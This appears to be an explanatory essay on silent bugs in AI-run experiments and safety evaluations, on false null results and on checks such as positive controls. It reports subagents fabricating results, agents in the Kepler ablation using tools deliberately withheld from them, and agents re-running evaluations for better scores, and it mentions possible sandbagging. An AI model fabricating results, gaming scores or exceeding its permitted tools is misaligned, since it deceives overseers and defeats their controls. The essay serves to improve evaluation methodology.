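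The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute said that the personality traits were hand-picked and that one measure might be circular. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent had concluded no signal would work after trying a few that failed. These objections concern judgment and design, and the published comments mention no fault in the code.

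That is weak evidence that the code was correct, because the reviewers were grading a paper. Africa also wrote that the heavy hedging often obscured "what was actually done and found". A reader who can't tell what an agent is reporting that it did is unlikely to notice that its code did something else.

Kirgis and colleagues read all the code that the agents committed, along with the raw model calls, looking for experiments or data that an agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its conclusion more attractive. They found none. In five cases, a subagent (a model to which the main agent delegates work) made up or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents, and it caught all five.

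The logs also record a statistical error in the tabular project. A replication on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, and when the agent checked the calculation, it found a mistake. It is encouraging that the agent caught this, but the result was surprising, and an error that supported the negative finding might not have prompted a check.

Such an error would matter a lot in this project, because a bug that weakens a detector also produces a negative result. In its final review of the paper, the agent pointed out that bugs could also be in its own versions of other people's methods. It used these versions for its comparisons, which is weaker than testing against the released code.

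A repeat of the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar weaknesses, so the rejections probably don't reflect just one model or harness. Still, the study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also acknowledges that some of its leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

### How common silent bugs might be

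The two studies' results for Claude Opus 4.8 differ partly because they checked for different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception and found no misrepresentation in the model's two projects. The judge in *Into the Unknown* worked through a checklist and found mismatches between paper and code in all 15 of the model's submissions. Reporting ten seeds instead of nine fails the checklist but isn't an attempt to deceive anyone. The main agents in the shadow evaluations were also explicitly told to verify their helpers' work.

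Neither study counted silent bugs, so any estimate has to start from the mismatches between paper and code. The judge found mismatches in 80 of the 90 papers by the six weaker agents. If bugs, rather than misstatements or shortcuts, caused the mismatches in only a quarter of those papers, they would affect more than one paper in five, not counting bugs that leave paper and code in agreement. That fraction is a guess, but it would have to be very small for silent bugs to be rare in these agents' work.

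The rate is probably lower for the best agents. Sol and Opus 5.5 had mismatches in 10 of 30 papers, and Astra had none in 15. Even if the judge was right every time, that result for Astra is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, at the 95% confidence level. To find out how many bugs remain, an auditor would have to test the code itself against cases with known answers, which neither team did systematically.

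## Experiments in which the intervention never took effect

Several of the silent bugs described so far cause an experiment to run without the change it was supposed to test. For example, the e-fold setting stayed at 2, and the detached loss in the Dreamer project did not affect training. The treated and control runs then receive the same treatment, and the experiment usually ends in a false null, a finding of no effect when there is one. These bugs are easier to reason about than most because researchers can calculate how much of the true effect should survive. A direct measurement can also often show that the intervention was missing, even if nobody knows what the right result would have been.

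### Where the intervention gets lost

The simplest case is an option that the code never reads. Looking up a value under the wrong name has the same effect. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) lists conclusions that its team had to void or correct. One script searched for a rule to predict risk, but it used a wrong key, so three of its features were always missing. The corrected script found no rule either, so the null result was right in this case. A more serious fault was in the gateway, the software that relays messages between an agent and its model. When a reply from Claude arrived in several parts, the gateway dropped the tool calls. The fault affected all eight Claude runs in an earlier study, and the team excluded them.

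An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while the original weights stay fixed. In LoRA, the most common kind, the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are much smaller matrices (leaving aside a scaling constant). B starts at zero, so if the adapter never trained or its trained weights failed to load, BA is exactly zero and the model behaves as if it had no adapter.

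*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 40 public LoRA adapters per base-model family from the Hugging Face Hub. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% were for a different base model from the one specified, and another 18% had weights close to zero. The mismatched adapters may work well on their own base, so the 66% is not a defect rate. An adapter with near-zero weights leaves the model almost unchanged, while one trained for a related model can load without an error and change the outputs in unintended ways.

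A bug can also make an intervention much weaker than planned. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a paper on document-level adapters, describes four silent errors, each of which produced a clean result that the team was prepared to report. One came from a default setting in TRL, a training library, which cut every training text to 1,024 tokens. The team's template put the document before the question and answer, so for 44% of the documents no training example kept any of its answer. Another error was in the team's own code for averaging N adapters. The code should have multiplied each update BA by 1/N, but it multiplied both B and A by 1/N, which scaled the update by 1/N². With four adapters, each would contribute a sixteenth of its trained strength instead of a quarter.

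A configuration error can leave weights frozen that should train. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning for recognizing unsafe prompts. In one condition, the configuration listed only the last part of a new output layer as trainable, so the rest kept its initial values. The team noticed this after the runs and repeated the condition with the whole layer trained. The team had also planned to vary the scaffold (the text around each prompt), but the scoring script put every variant inside the training scaffold. The team no longer reports that comparison as a test of the scaffold.

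Steering is another technique that can silently do nothing. It adds a vector v to a model's internal activations h, so that a layer passes on h + αv, where α sets the strength. Programmers usually do this with a hook, a function that runs whenever the layer does. If a hook computes new activations but doesn't return them, PyTorch keeps the old ones and raises no error. A hook on one copy of a model also does nothing if a different copy generates the text. Papers probably rarely describe these bugs, because teams fix the ones they notice and otherwise report that steering had no effect.

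A cache can keep even a working hook from affecting the results. For example, a script might save each answer under the model's name and the prompt to avoid generating the same answer twice. If the steering strength isn't part of that label, the treated run will retrieve the control run's answers.

Sometimes the method never runs, and the agent draws a conclusion about it anyway. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) mentions an agent whose experiment ran out of memory and who concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The cause was an unnecessary copy of a large matrix, and without that copy the method clearly beat the baseline. The crash appeared in the logs, but someone who read only the agent's conclusion would have missed it.

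### How much of the effect survives

Suppose an intervention raises accuracy by τ in every run it reaches, and that accuracy would otherwise average μ. If it reaches a share p of the treated runs and a share q of the control runs, the treated runs average μ + pτ and the control runs μ + qτ. The expected difference is therefore

(μ + pτ) − (μ + qτ) = (p − q)τ.

A smaller difference takes many more runs to detect. With a standard deviation of σ in each condition, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% significance level if each condition has about

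n = 15.7 σ² / Δ²

runs. Suppose the true effect is 1 point of accuracy and σ is 2 points. If the intervention reaches every treated run and no control run, 63 runs per condition are enough. If it reaches only a quarter of the treated runs, the expected difference is 0.25 points, and each condition needs about 1,000 runs, or 16 times as many. An experimenter who didn't know this and stopped at 63 would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the effect.

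| Treated runs reached (p) | Control runs reached (q) | Share of the effect left | Runs needed, relative to a clean experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

When p equals q, more runs only narrow the confidence interval around zero, which makes the false null look more convincing. If q is larger than p, a helpful intervention will appear harmful.

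An experimenter who knows p and q can divide the observed difference by p − q to estimate τ, but this also multiplies the noise. Dropping the treated runs that the intervention missed is risky, because the remaining runs may be unusual. For example, if a reminder appears only at step 50, only agents that get that far receive it, and they may be better than average.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example involving agents that carry out security tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed a task in which it had to find a value and use it again later. To test whether it was forgetting the value, the researchers set up five pairs of runs, with both runs in a pair using the same task instance. One run was meant to receive a reminder of the value and the other a placebo message. Both runs got far enough for the message to appear in only two of the pairs, and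 all four of those runs succeeded. The experiment provided almost no information about memory, because many runs failed before the agent had found the value.

The team then tested an earlier hint about which services used which protocol. Among 87 pairs, the agent found the value in 95.4% of the runs with the hint and 65.5% of those with a placebo. Both messages arrived after the second completed command, so their content could not influence which runs got that far. This makes it much safer to exclude the runs that never received a message. The same hint had the opposite effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

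### A control group that used the withheld tools

*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the control runs also received the treatment. Kepler is a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small visual games that come without instructions. An agent using Kepler writes a program that predicts the result of each action, tests the program against everything seen so far, and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 5, Kepler scored 100 on all 25 public games.

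To measure how much the harness contributed, Wu ran an ablation with the same model and games but gave the agents only one tool for looking at the game and one for acting in it. However, the agents' folders were inside the project's repository, and the withheld tools were on the same disk. All six control agents found them. Three copied the tools into their own folders, and the others wrote short programs that ran the originals. Each agent made between 92 and 9,148 calls to the withheld tools.

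Because p and q both equal 1, the expected difference is zero however much the harness helps. Wu had already published a claim that the harness's net advantage was "roughly zero", but has since withdrawn it. No valid ablation has replaced this one, so the advantage remains unmeasured.

The withdrawn claim may still be close to true for Claude. Wu cites another developer's result in which Claude Code, with an 11-line prompt, scored 96.2 on its first attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7 with the same prompt, compared with 95.97 in Kepler. These comparisons are uncontrolled, but they suggest that the harness may help GPT-5.6 Sol much more than Claude.

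The fault in the control runs was in the setup, not in a malfunctioning program. The setup relied only on an instruction and the location of some files to keep the agents from using the tools. Wu doesn't say whether a person or an agent wrote it. The records of tool calls revealed the problem, which the scores could not have done. Wu's audit of 330 archived runs flagged these six and no others.

Kepler also had a fault in the treatment condition. Its planning tool, `bfs.py`, crashed every time an agent called it. The agents wrote their own searches and kept winning, so the fault remained through five full evaluations. An ablation that removed the tool would have shown no difference, and an experimenter could have wrongly concluded that planning doesn't help.

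### Code that the compiler left out

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), a field report from OpenAI and outside contributors, describes a case where an edit with no effect turned out to be useful. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute and others used Claude Code to rewrite STAR, a program that matches fragments of RNA to their places in a genome. STAR has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, including blocks marked `#ifdef`, which the compiler leaves out unless a particular option is set. Blocks meant only for long fragments were inactive in the version that processes short ones, but the agent repeatedly treated them as running code and based decisions about the algorithm on them.

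The team later let the agent edit STAR itself, so it could add debug output and follow a single fragment through both programs. Edits inside the inactive blocks changed nothing, which forced the agent to look further. The agent had misread STAR's code, which was correct.

When an edit doesn't change the output, the edited code may be irrelevant to the output or may never have run. An agent testing a new idea inside an inactive block would see the same score as before and could conclude that the idea was useless. The agent can check whether the block runs by adding a line that should stop the program. If the program doesn't stop, the block isn't running. If the compiler skips the block, even a line of nonsense will usually compile without an error.

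### How the same fault can produce a positive result

An unapplied intervention leads to a difference of zero only if the conditions are otherwise alike. If δ stands for the effect of everything else that differs between them, the expected difference is

(p − q)τ + δ.

When p equals q, the experiment measures only δ, which could come from a damaged control condition, a different setting or a leaked answer. An experimenter who assumes that the intervention took effect will attribute the result to the intervention.

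*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes a damaged control condition that the researchers found in their own project. They studied language models that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. They edited the models to stop this and measured how much less often a simulated supervisor had to step in. They developed their harness with an LLM coding assistant under their direction.

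With one model, OLMo-3, the harness didn't stop at the token that ends a reply, so replies ended with the first word of the next turn. A correct answer such as "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user", which the harness misread. This made the unedited model look worse than it was and made every edit the team compared with it look better.

The team's score shows how much this can matter. If B is the burden on the supervisor, an edit's score is

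(B_unedited − B_edited) / B_unedited,

and an edit needs at least 50% to pass. Suppose an edit reduces the burden from 1.0 to 0.7, a score of 30%. If a bug raises the unedited model's burden to 1.5, the score becomes 53% and the same edit passes. A bug that affects both conditions can also flatter the edit, as long as it hurts the edited model less.

Zavattari and colleagues found the bug by comparing the unedited model with its own earlier behavior. They required the harness to reproduce the rate at which the model asked needless questions when they first collected data. After the repair, the rates agreed to within 8 points in all 13 evaluations, though the check could still miss a bug with a smaller effect. On the repaired harness, the team's preferred method, which edits only a few layers, failed on OLMo-3 because the model also asked fewer of the questions it should have asked (79 instead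 of 94). Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers passed.

*Mostly Reading* trained its adapters on a model stored in 4-bit numbers, but for some tests it first evaluated them after merging them into a 16-bit version. When it used the 4-bit model throughout, one condition's gain over the base model fell by 0.059 and was no longer clearly above zero.

Wu reports two more examples. In one run, the agent read all 2,172 lines of the game's source code and scored 100 without modeling the game. Wu had cited this run as evidence that the harness worked, but a clean rerun scored 46.91. In the other example, a new version of the harness was meant to let an agent replay a game it had won, using a shorter solution. An earlier line in the script rejected every replay request, so the new code never ran. That version still scored 2.5 points higher than the previous one, and Wu's table of versions lists the replay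 feature among its additions. Someone who saw only the table could credit the feature with part of the gain.

This sort of mistaken credit is more likely when an agent changes several things at once. *The Agentic Researcher* reports that agents often combine a change that has just worked with a new idea in the next experiment. If the new idea never takes effect, the combination still beats the original baseline.

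Chance can also make an intervention that never took effect look successful. If an agent tries 20 inert variants and tests each one with fresh seeds at the 5% level, the probability of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If both conditions used the same seeds and the program were fully repeatable, an inert variant would reproduce the control run exactly, which would expose the bug.

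### Checking that the intervention was applied

A manipulation check is a measurement, separate from the outcome, of whether the intervention was applied. The idea comes from experiments on people. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), participants worked with an AI assistant under six conditions and rated whether it had questioned their decision. The average rating was 2.52 when the assistant simply complied, 2.57 in a condition the paper calls artifact substitution, and between 4.02 and 5.00 in the four conditions in which it openly challenged or consulted the participant. These ratings show that participants experienced substitution much like ordinary help. Showing that the substitution took place requires a record of what the assistant delivered, because a substitution that nobody noticed would get the same ratings as one that never happened.

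A check on software also has to measure something that only the intervention would change. AI Scientist-v2 applied its penalty to the wrong layer and then measured it on that same layer. The script in the Keras bug printed the learning rate the user had set instead of the one in use.

The log should therefore record what happened in the run as well as what the configuration requested. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), two agents tested the project's apparatus for 65.5 hours and exposed more than a dozen cases in which a success signal referred to the wrong thing. These included a job-submission module that had never run and a program that would have supplied the wrong database while reporting a successful check. The project then required that success be judged from the files produced.

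Shao and colleagues record separately whether each run reached the point of intervention and whether the message was delivered. For steering, the equivalent would be recording how many times the hook ran and how far it moved the activations. For an adapter, it would be recording the size of BA and the change in the model's output scores on a few fixed prompts. A script can check for a frozen weight by comparing it before and after a training step. The same measurements should be taken in the control runs, where the hook count should be zero. In Kepler, a count of tool calls would have shown the problem before anyone compared the scores.

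The clearest warning sign is a treated run whose output matches the control run's bit for bit. A real change to the activations almost always alters at least the last digits of the output scores, so identical scores on a few hundred prompts are strong evidence that the intervention never reached the model. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer. It works best on the raw scores, because weak steering can change them without changing which word scores highest, leaving the generated text the same. If the intervention is meant to apply only to certain prompts, the test should use those prompts, since the scores on others will be identical even when the code works.

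A difference between the two runs is weaker evidence that the intervention took effect, because random sampling and small numerical variations also change outputs. Running the control condition twice shows how much outputs vary without the intervention.

Zavattari and colleagues built a similar test into their harness to check that different prompts produced different activations at the last position. An older conversion of OLMo-3 failed because one attention weight had never been filled in, which made the activations bit-identical across prompts. Without this test, the team would have drawn conclusions from steering a model whose internal state at that position didn't depend on the request. They first excluded OLMo-3, then loaded it another way and included it as one of the study's five models.

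Their random control is less convincing. To steer a model, the team moved its activation along a chosen direction to the average of the cases in which the model had acted without asking. The control did the same along random directions. But along a random direction, those cases have nearly the same average as the others, so the activation hardly moves. The random directions changed at most 1 decision in 74, which shows that the steering code doesn't change decisions by itself, but not that an equally large push in a random direction would leave them unchanged. The team acknowledges this and did not record how far the activations moved. The random control also used the milder of two strengths, at which the real direction changed only 12–20% of decisions in four of the five models, compared with 72–97% at the strength used for the headline results.

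Checking that an intervention took effect makes a null result much more informative. Before any steering, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) confirmed that a hook of zero strength reproduced the normal output exactly. It also confirmed that the effect grew with the strength and reached the output scores. In the main experiments, steering still didn't reliably improve the answers. On held-out tasks, the best variant succeeded in 23 of 48 samples (0.479), compared with 22 (0.458) for a random direction and 21 (0.438) without steering. The checks make an unattached hook an unlikely explanation, though a test with so few samples could easily miss a small benefit.

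*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports a similar null result with 512 test problems for each setting. Steering changed the length of the model's answers and how often its expressions could be parsed, but it did not consistently produce more correct answers. The change in length serves as a manipulation check, because an intervention that never reached the model could not have caused it.

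## False null results in safety and dangerous-capability experiments

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer system. Other safety experiments test whether a model tends to behave badly, for example by deceiving its user. In both, silent bugs often make the capability or behavior appear absent. An agent with broken tools can't complete an attack, a run that stops early may end before the model deceives anyone, and a grader that can't read an answer often records a zero.

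A null result in a safety or dangerous-capability experiment is reassuring, so developers are likely to scrutinize it less than an alarming one. Bugs can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, but someone is more likely to notice those, because an alarming result gives the developer a strong reason to look for mistakes in the test.

### How much a null result proves

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability. A test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is there and wrongly reports it 5% of the time when it isn't. A model with the capability then gets a null result 10% of the time, and a model without it 95% of the time. After a null, the probability that the model has the capability is

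0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

Now suppose that the harness is silently broken in 20% of such tests, and that a broken harness always returns a null. A model with the capability gets a null with probability 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.28, and a model without it with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96. The null now leaves a probability of

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.96) ≈ 23%.

Making the test more sensitive doesn't help much. Even if a working harness always detected the capability, a null result would still leave a 17% chance that the model has it. Repeating the test on the same harness doesn't help much either, because a broken harness will fail the same way every time.

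| Chance that the harness is broken | Probability of the capability after one null | After two nulls on the same harness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 13% | 6% |
| 20% | 23% | 18% |
| 50% | 36% | 35% |

A positive result means there is a 95% probability that the model has the capability, whether or not harnesses sometimes break in this way, because a harness broken this way never returns a positive.

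The 20% figure is an assumption, and real faults usually hide part of a capability rather than all of it. Still, the calculation shows that once a test is fairly sensitive, most of the remaining doubt about a null result can come from possible faults in the harness.

### Failures that come from the test

The guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, distinguish real failures, which reflect a limit of the model, from spurious ones. METR advises evaluators to fix the spurious failures on a set of development tasks before treating the failures that remain on the test tasks as real.

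METR applied this distinction to the older model GPT-4o. Human annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 as spurious, meaning that better training or a better scaffold could probably remove them, and 68 as real. The other 6 needed fixes specific to the task. Some of the spurious failures came from the model's reasoning rather than the harness, such as when it abruptly jumped to a conclusion. In another, the model filled a tool call with blank space and the run ended, which better error handling could have prevented.

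METR also tested whether runs that ended in spurious failures could otherwise have succeeded. In ten failed runs where the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, METR went back to that point and resampled the agent's next action until it no longer contained the mistake. Four of the ten then succeeded. Some of these might have succeeded on a plain retry, so the fix may not account for all four.

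*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks ten times each. One model, anonymized as B4, refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often did so by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded the refused attempts as failures. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it hadn't tried.

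AISI's headline score counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This protects against occasional refusals, because a model that refuses 30% of the time at random will almost never refuse ten times in a row. It doesn't help if refusals cluster on certain tasks. AISI plotted ten tasks that no model had solved, and on seven of them B4 had run hardly any commands.

AISI also found that two models had barely used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set reasoning to "high". Anyone who read only the configuration would have thought the test had measured these models' full capability.

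*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two cases in which grading faults lowered a model's score. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict grading in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. In the paper's own study of an airline customer-service benchmark, task errors and ambiguities led to a nearly 50% underestimate of how often frontier agents solve a task five times out of five. That measure is very sensitive to faults, since if a fault spoils one attempt in ten at random, only 59% of tasks get five clean attempts.

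Conflicting instructions can have the same effect as a bad parser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a benchmark that allowed agents to abstain, but the scaffold told them to return an answer anyway and to set a separate field to "false". Some models therefore gave their reason for abstaining as the answer, which lowered their accuracy.

### Runs that the grader skipped

The same leaderboard, HAL, later turned out to have a larger fault. It includes TAU-bench Airline, the customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than a scaffold written for the benchmark. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced this gap to the grader.

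TAU-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a certain tool or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and exited before the customer replied, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded the conversation as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of the specialized scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the general-purpose agent's.

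Liu graded the rest by replaying the agent's recorded actions, without rerunning any model. The general agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass them. The tasks that require a database change give better evidence. Accuracy on those rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and all 23 newly passed conversations contained the required change, so HAL had recorded these solved tasks as failures.

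Liu found an even larger error in τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench that lets users regrade old runs with newer code. The program identifies "solo" mode runs by one specific agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the program rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools those runs had used. The files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual calls but no error, and reported the scores as usual.

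Neither benchmark tests a dangerous capability, but tests of hacking skill also need a rule for when a run ends and code that restores the environment. HAL's maintainers confirmed the grading fault within five weeks and now describe the general agent's scores as a lower bound.

### One timeout, four results

A score may not show a fault even when the harness detects it. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined how 50 widely used repositories for testing and training agents handle failed runs. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. In 11 cases the code absorbed serious failures into the score, in 31 it dropped failures without a visible count, and in 9 it logged them somewhere else. The total is 51 because one repository has two ways of scoring.

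Masters and colleagues illustrate the problem with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. The harness tests each fix in a Docker container, which is an isolated environment. If one container times out in the middle of its tests, they say, four harnesses would treat that task differently.

| Harness | What happens to the task | Its contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Official SWE-bench | Counts as a failure | 0 out of N |
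| verifiers | A retry may rescue it | 1 out of N |
| SWE-agent | Disappears from the submission | 0 out of N − 1 |
| mini-swe-agent | Disappears from the submission | 0 out of N − 1 |

Timeouts can distort a score when there are many of them. Suppose 20 of 100 containers time out and the agent solves 40 of the other 80 tasks. A harness that counts timeouts as failures reports 40%, and one that drops them reports 50%. The 50% figure is a fair estimate if the timeouts are random, but it is too high if they mostly affect hard tasks with long tests. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which rule the harness used or whether anything timed out.

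Masters and colleagues inferred these results from the code without running the four harnesses. Some of the details are doubtful. The retry in verifiers applies to fetching the test specification, so it might not rescue a timeout during the tests, and the fault they cite in mini-swe-agent occurs when someone interrupts the program. A comparison of real submissions supports the general point. Two agents using the same version of GPT-4o were 15.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, but one had submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks and the other for 4. When Masters and colleagues left out the missing submissions, the gap shrank to 13.3 points.

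The default value that code assigns after a failure matters especially in tests of harmful behavior. Part of OpenAI's Evals library assigns the lowest available score when a language-model judge returns an unreadable verdict. Every unreadable verdict therefore counts as good behavior if high scores indicate harmful behavior. If high scores indicate safe behavior, the same default produces false alarms, which people are more likely to investigate.

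A test can also miss harmful behavior if it checks what an agent writes but not which tools it calls. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed data from GAP, a benchmark that records both. Of 4,855 responses with harmless text, 1,002 (about 21%) came with a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of these the agent had refused the request in its text. A grader that read only the text would have classified all 1,002 as safe.

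### A worked positive control

A positive control is a run in which the effect is known to exist, so it shows whether an experiment can detect it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends suspecting a broken task or grader when a model scores 0% over many trials. It also mentions tasks whose reference solution doesn't pass. A positive control would reveal this problem.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 40 hacking tasks. Each hides a code word, called a flag, behind a weakness in a program. The agent can run commands and submit flags, and it scores 0 out of 40. The evaluator could then run four controls:

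- A script carries out a known solution to each task, using the same tools, time limits and grader. It should score 40. If it scores 31, no agent could have passed the other nine.
- The model attempts an easy version of each task, with the same prompt but with the flag in a readable file. It should solve nearly all of them. A script never refuses and always writes the flag in the right format, so only a real model can expose a prompt that triggers refusals or a parser that rejects correct answers.
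- The model attempts another easy version, in which the flag appears late in the run and at the end of a very long output. This reveals whether the harness cuts off outputs or ends runs too early.
- An agent that does nothing attempts all 40 tasks. This is a negative control, and it should score 0.

AISI's model B4 would probably have failed the second control by refusing. The do-nothing agent would have exposed the airline tasks that an agent can pass without acting.

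Controls need to use the same code path as the real runs. In τ²-bench, Liu graded a file from the agent with the recognized name and got the original score back. That file would have passed as a control, even though the four other files lost most of their points. Similarly, a script that ended its TAU-bench conversations in the expected way would have passed without revealing that the grader was skipping half of the general agent's conversations.

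Passing the controls makes the null result more convincing. If the controls catch three quarters of broken harnesses and never reject a working one, passing them lowers the chance that the harness is broken from 20% to about 6% (0.05/0.85). The probability that the model has the capability, which was 23% after the null result, falls to 14%. The controls can't show that the prompt and scaffold are good enough for the hard tasks, or rule out that the model deliberately underperformed on them.

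Evaluators can also read the transcripts. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many transcripts a reviewer has to read without finding a fault to conclude that fewer than 5% contain one. If the true rate is 5% and the reviewer notices 80% of faults, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)ⁿ.

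This falls below 5% at about 75 transcripts, or about 120 for an automated scanner that notices only half of the faults. A fault that affects only a few tasks could still go unnoticed, because the calculation treats the transcripts as independent. Mohl and colleagues also found few clear faults in ordinary transcripts, so they planted some by altering tasks and prompts and used these to develop their scanners, which is close to a positive control for the reviewer.

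### Safety research run by agents

The harness faults described so far were in software that people develop and maintain. Some may have used coding assistants, but none of the accounts attributes a fault to a research agent. There is much less evidence about false nulls in safety research that agents conduct themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which reports a large project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows how they could arise but doesn't document a case in which an agent's silent bug hid an effect.

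The project used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten problems in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They wrote programs that each trained a model for about half an hour, and a separate evaluator scored the results. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

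For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If the baseline is 0.4 and the trained model scores 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. This discourages agents from optimizing for a single benchmark, but a fault that affects only one benchmark can then hide a good method. If a method closes half the gap on three benchmarks but the trained model answers a fourth in a format the grader can't parse, the method scores zero, the same as one that never changed the model.

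Chen and colleagues ran further tests on only the best methods, using a benchmark that the agents had never seen, simulated conversations, and models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests would probably have caught a bug that only appeared to improve the model, but a good method that looked useless because of a bug would not have been tested this way. The agents also posted their results and code to a shared forum, so a false null could have discouraged the other four agents from trying the same idea, and they could have copied the bug along with the code.

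The project did have a safeguard against some silent bugs. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and a monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially. This check targets the mismatches between paper and code that other audits found only after the research was finished. It would probably miss a fault outside the agent's own code, such as the library default that cut off training texts in the study of document adapters. Another monitor checked the agents' records for deliberate cheating rather than bugs. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had evaluated the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance.

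Silent bugs could also affect comparisons with human ideas. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, implemented them, and trained each with three random seeds. For three of the seven problems the ideas covered, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Bugs or weak ideas could explain some of the zeros. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison because nobody revised the human ideas after seeing their results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts.

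In an ablation of the agents' own setup, removing internet access also did not detectably hurt performance. But there was only one run per condition, so a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A capability check that missed ten-point drops

The project's clearest weak null result doesn't seem to involve a bug. Safety training can make a model less capable, so the evaluator tested each trained model on 300 multiple-choice questions (MMLU), 200 math problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with checkable instructions (IFEval). It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the original model's.

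This rule allows large losses. At an accuracy of about 70% on 200 prompts, each interval extends more than 6 points in either direction, so the two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points. They reported ten methods, one for each problem, and all ten passed even though IFEval scores fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

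Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss. In its shorter account, Anthropic says that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It does caution that the methods may have harmed unmeasured capabilities, but instruction following was measured, and it got worse.

IFEval scores fell with all ten methods, a pattern the individual checks missed. If the methods had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The ten results aren't fully independent, because they involve only five original models, and methods for the same model share a baseline. But even five independent falls would have only a 1 in 32 chance.

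A better test could also have got more from the same data by comparing the original and trained models' results on each prompt, since both models answered the same prompts. Suppose the trained model fails 30 prompts that the original passed, and passes 10 that the original failed. Its score drops by 20 prompts, or 10 points, and the check would probably accept it. But if training had made no difference, gains and losses would be about equal, and their difference would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 prompts. A difference of 20 is more than three standard deviations, which is strong evidence of a real loss.

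A positive control would have shown the weakness before the project started. The team could have replaced enough of the original model's correct answers with wrong ones to lower its score by 10 points, then counted how often the check detected the drop. The team did avoid a related problem in the math test by letting the models write out their reasoning. Asking for the final answer alone reduced these small models' accuracy so much that the test could no longer have detected a decline.

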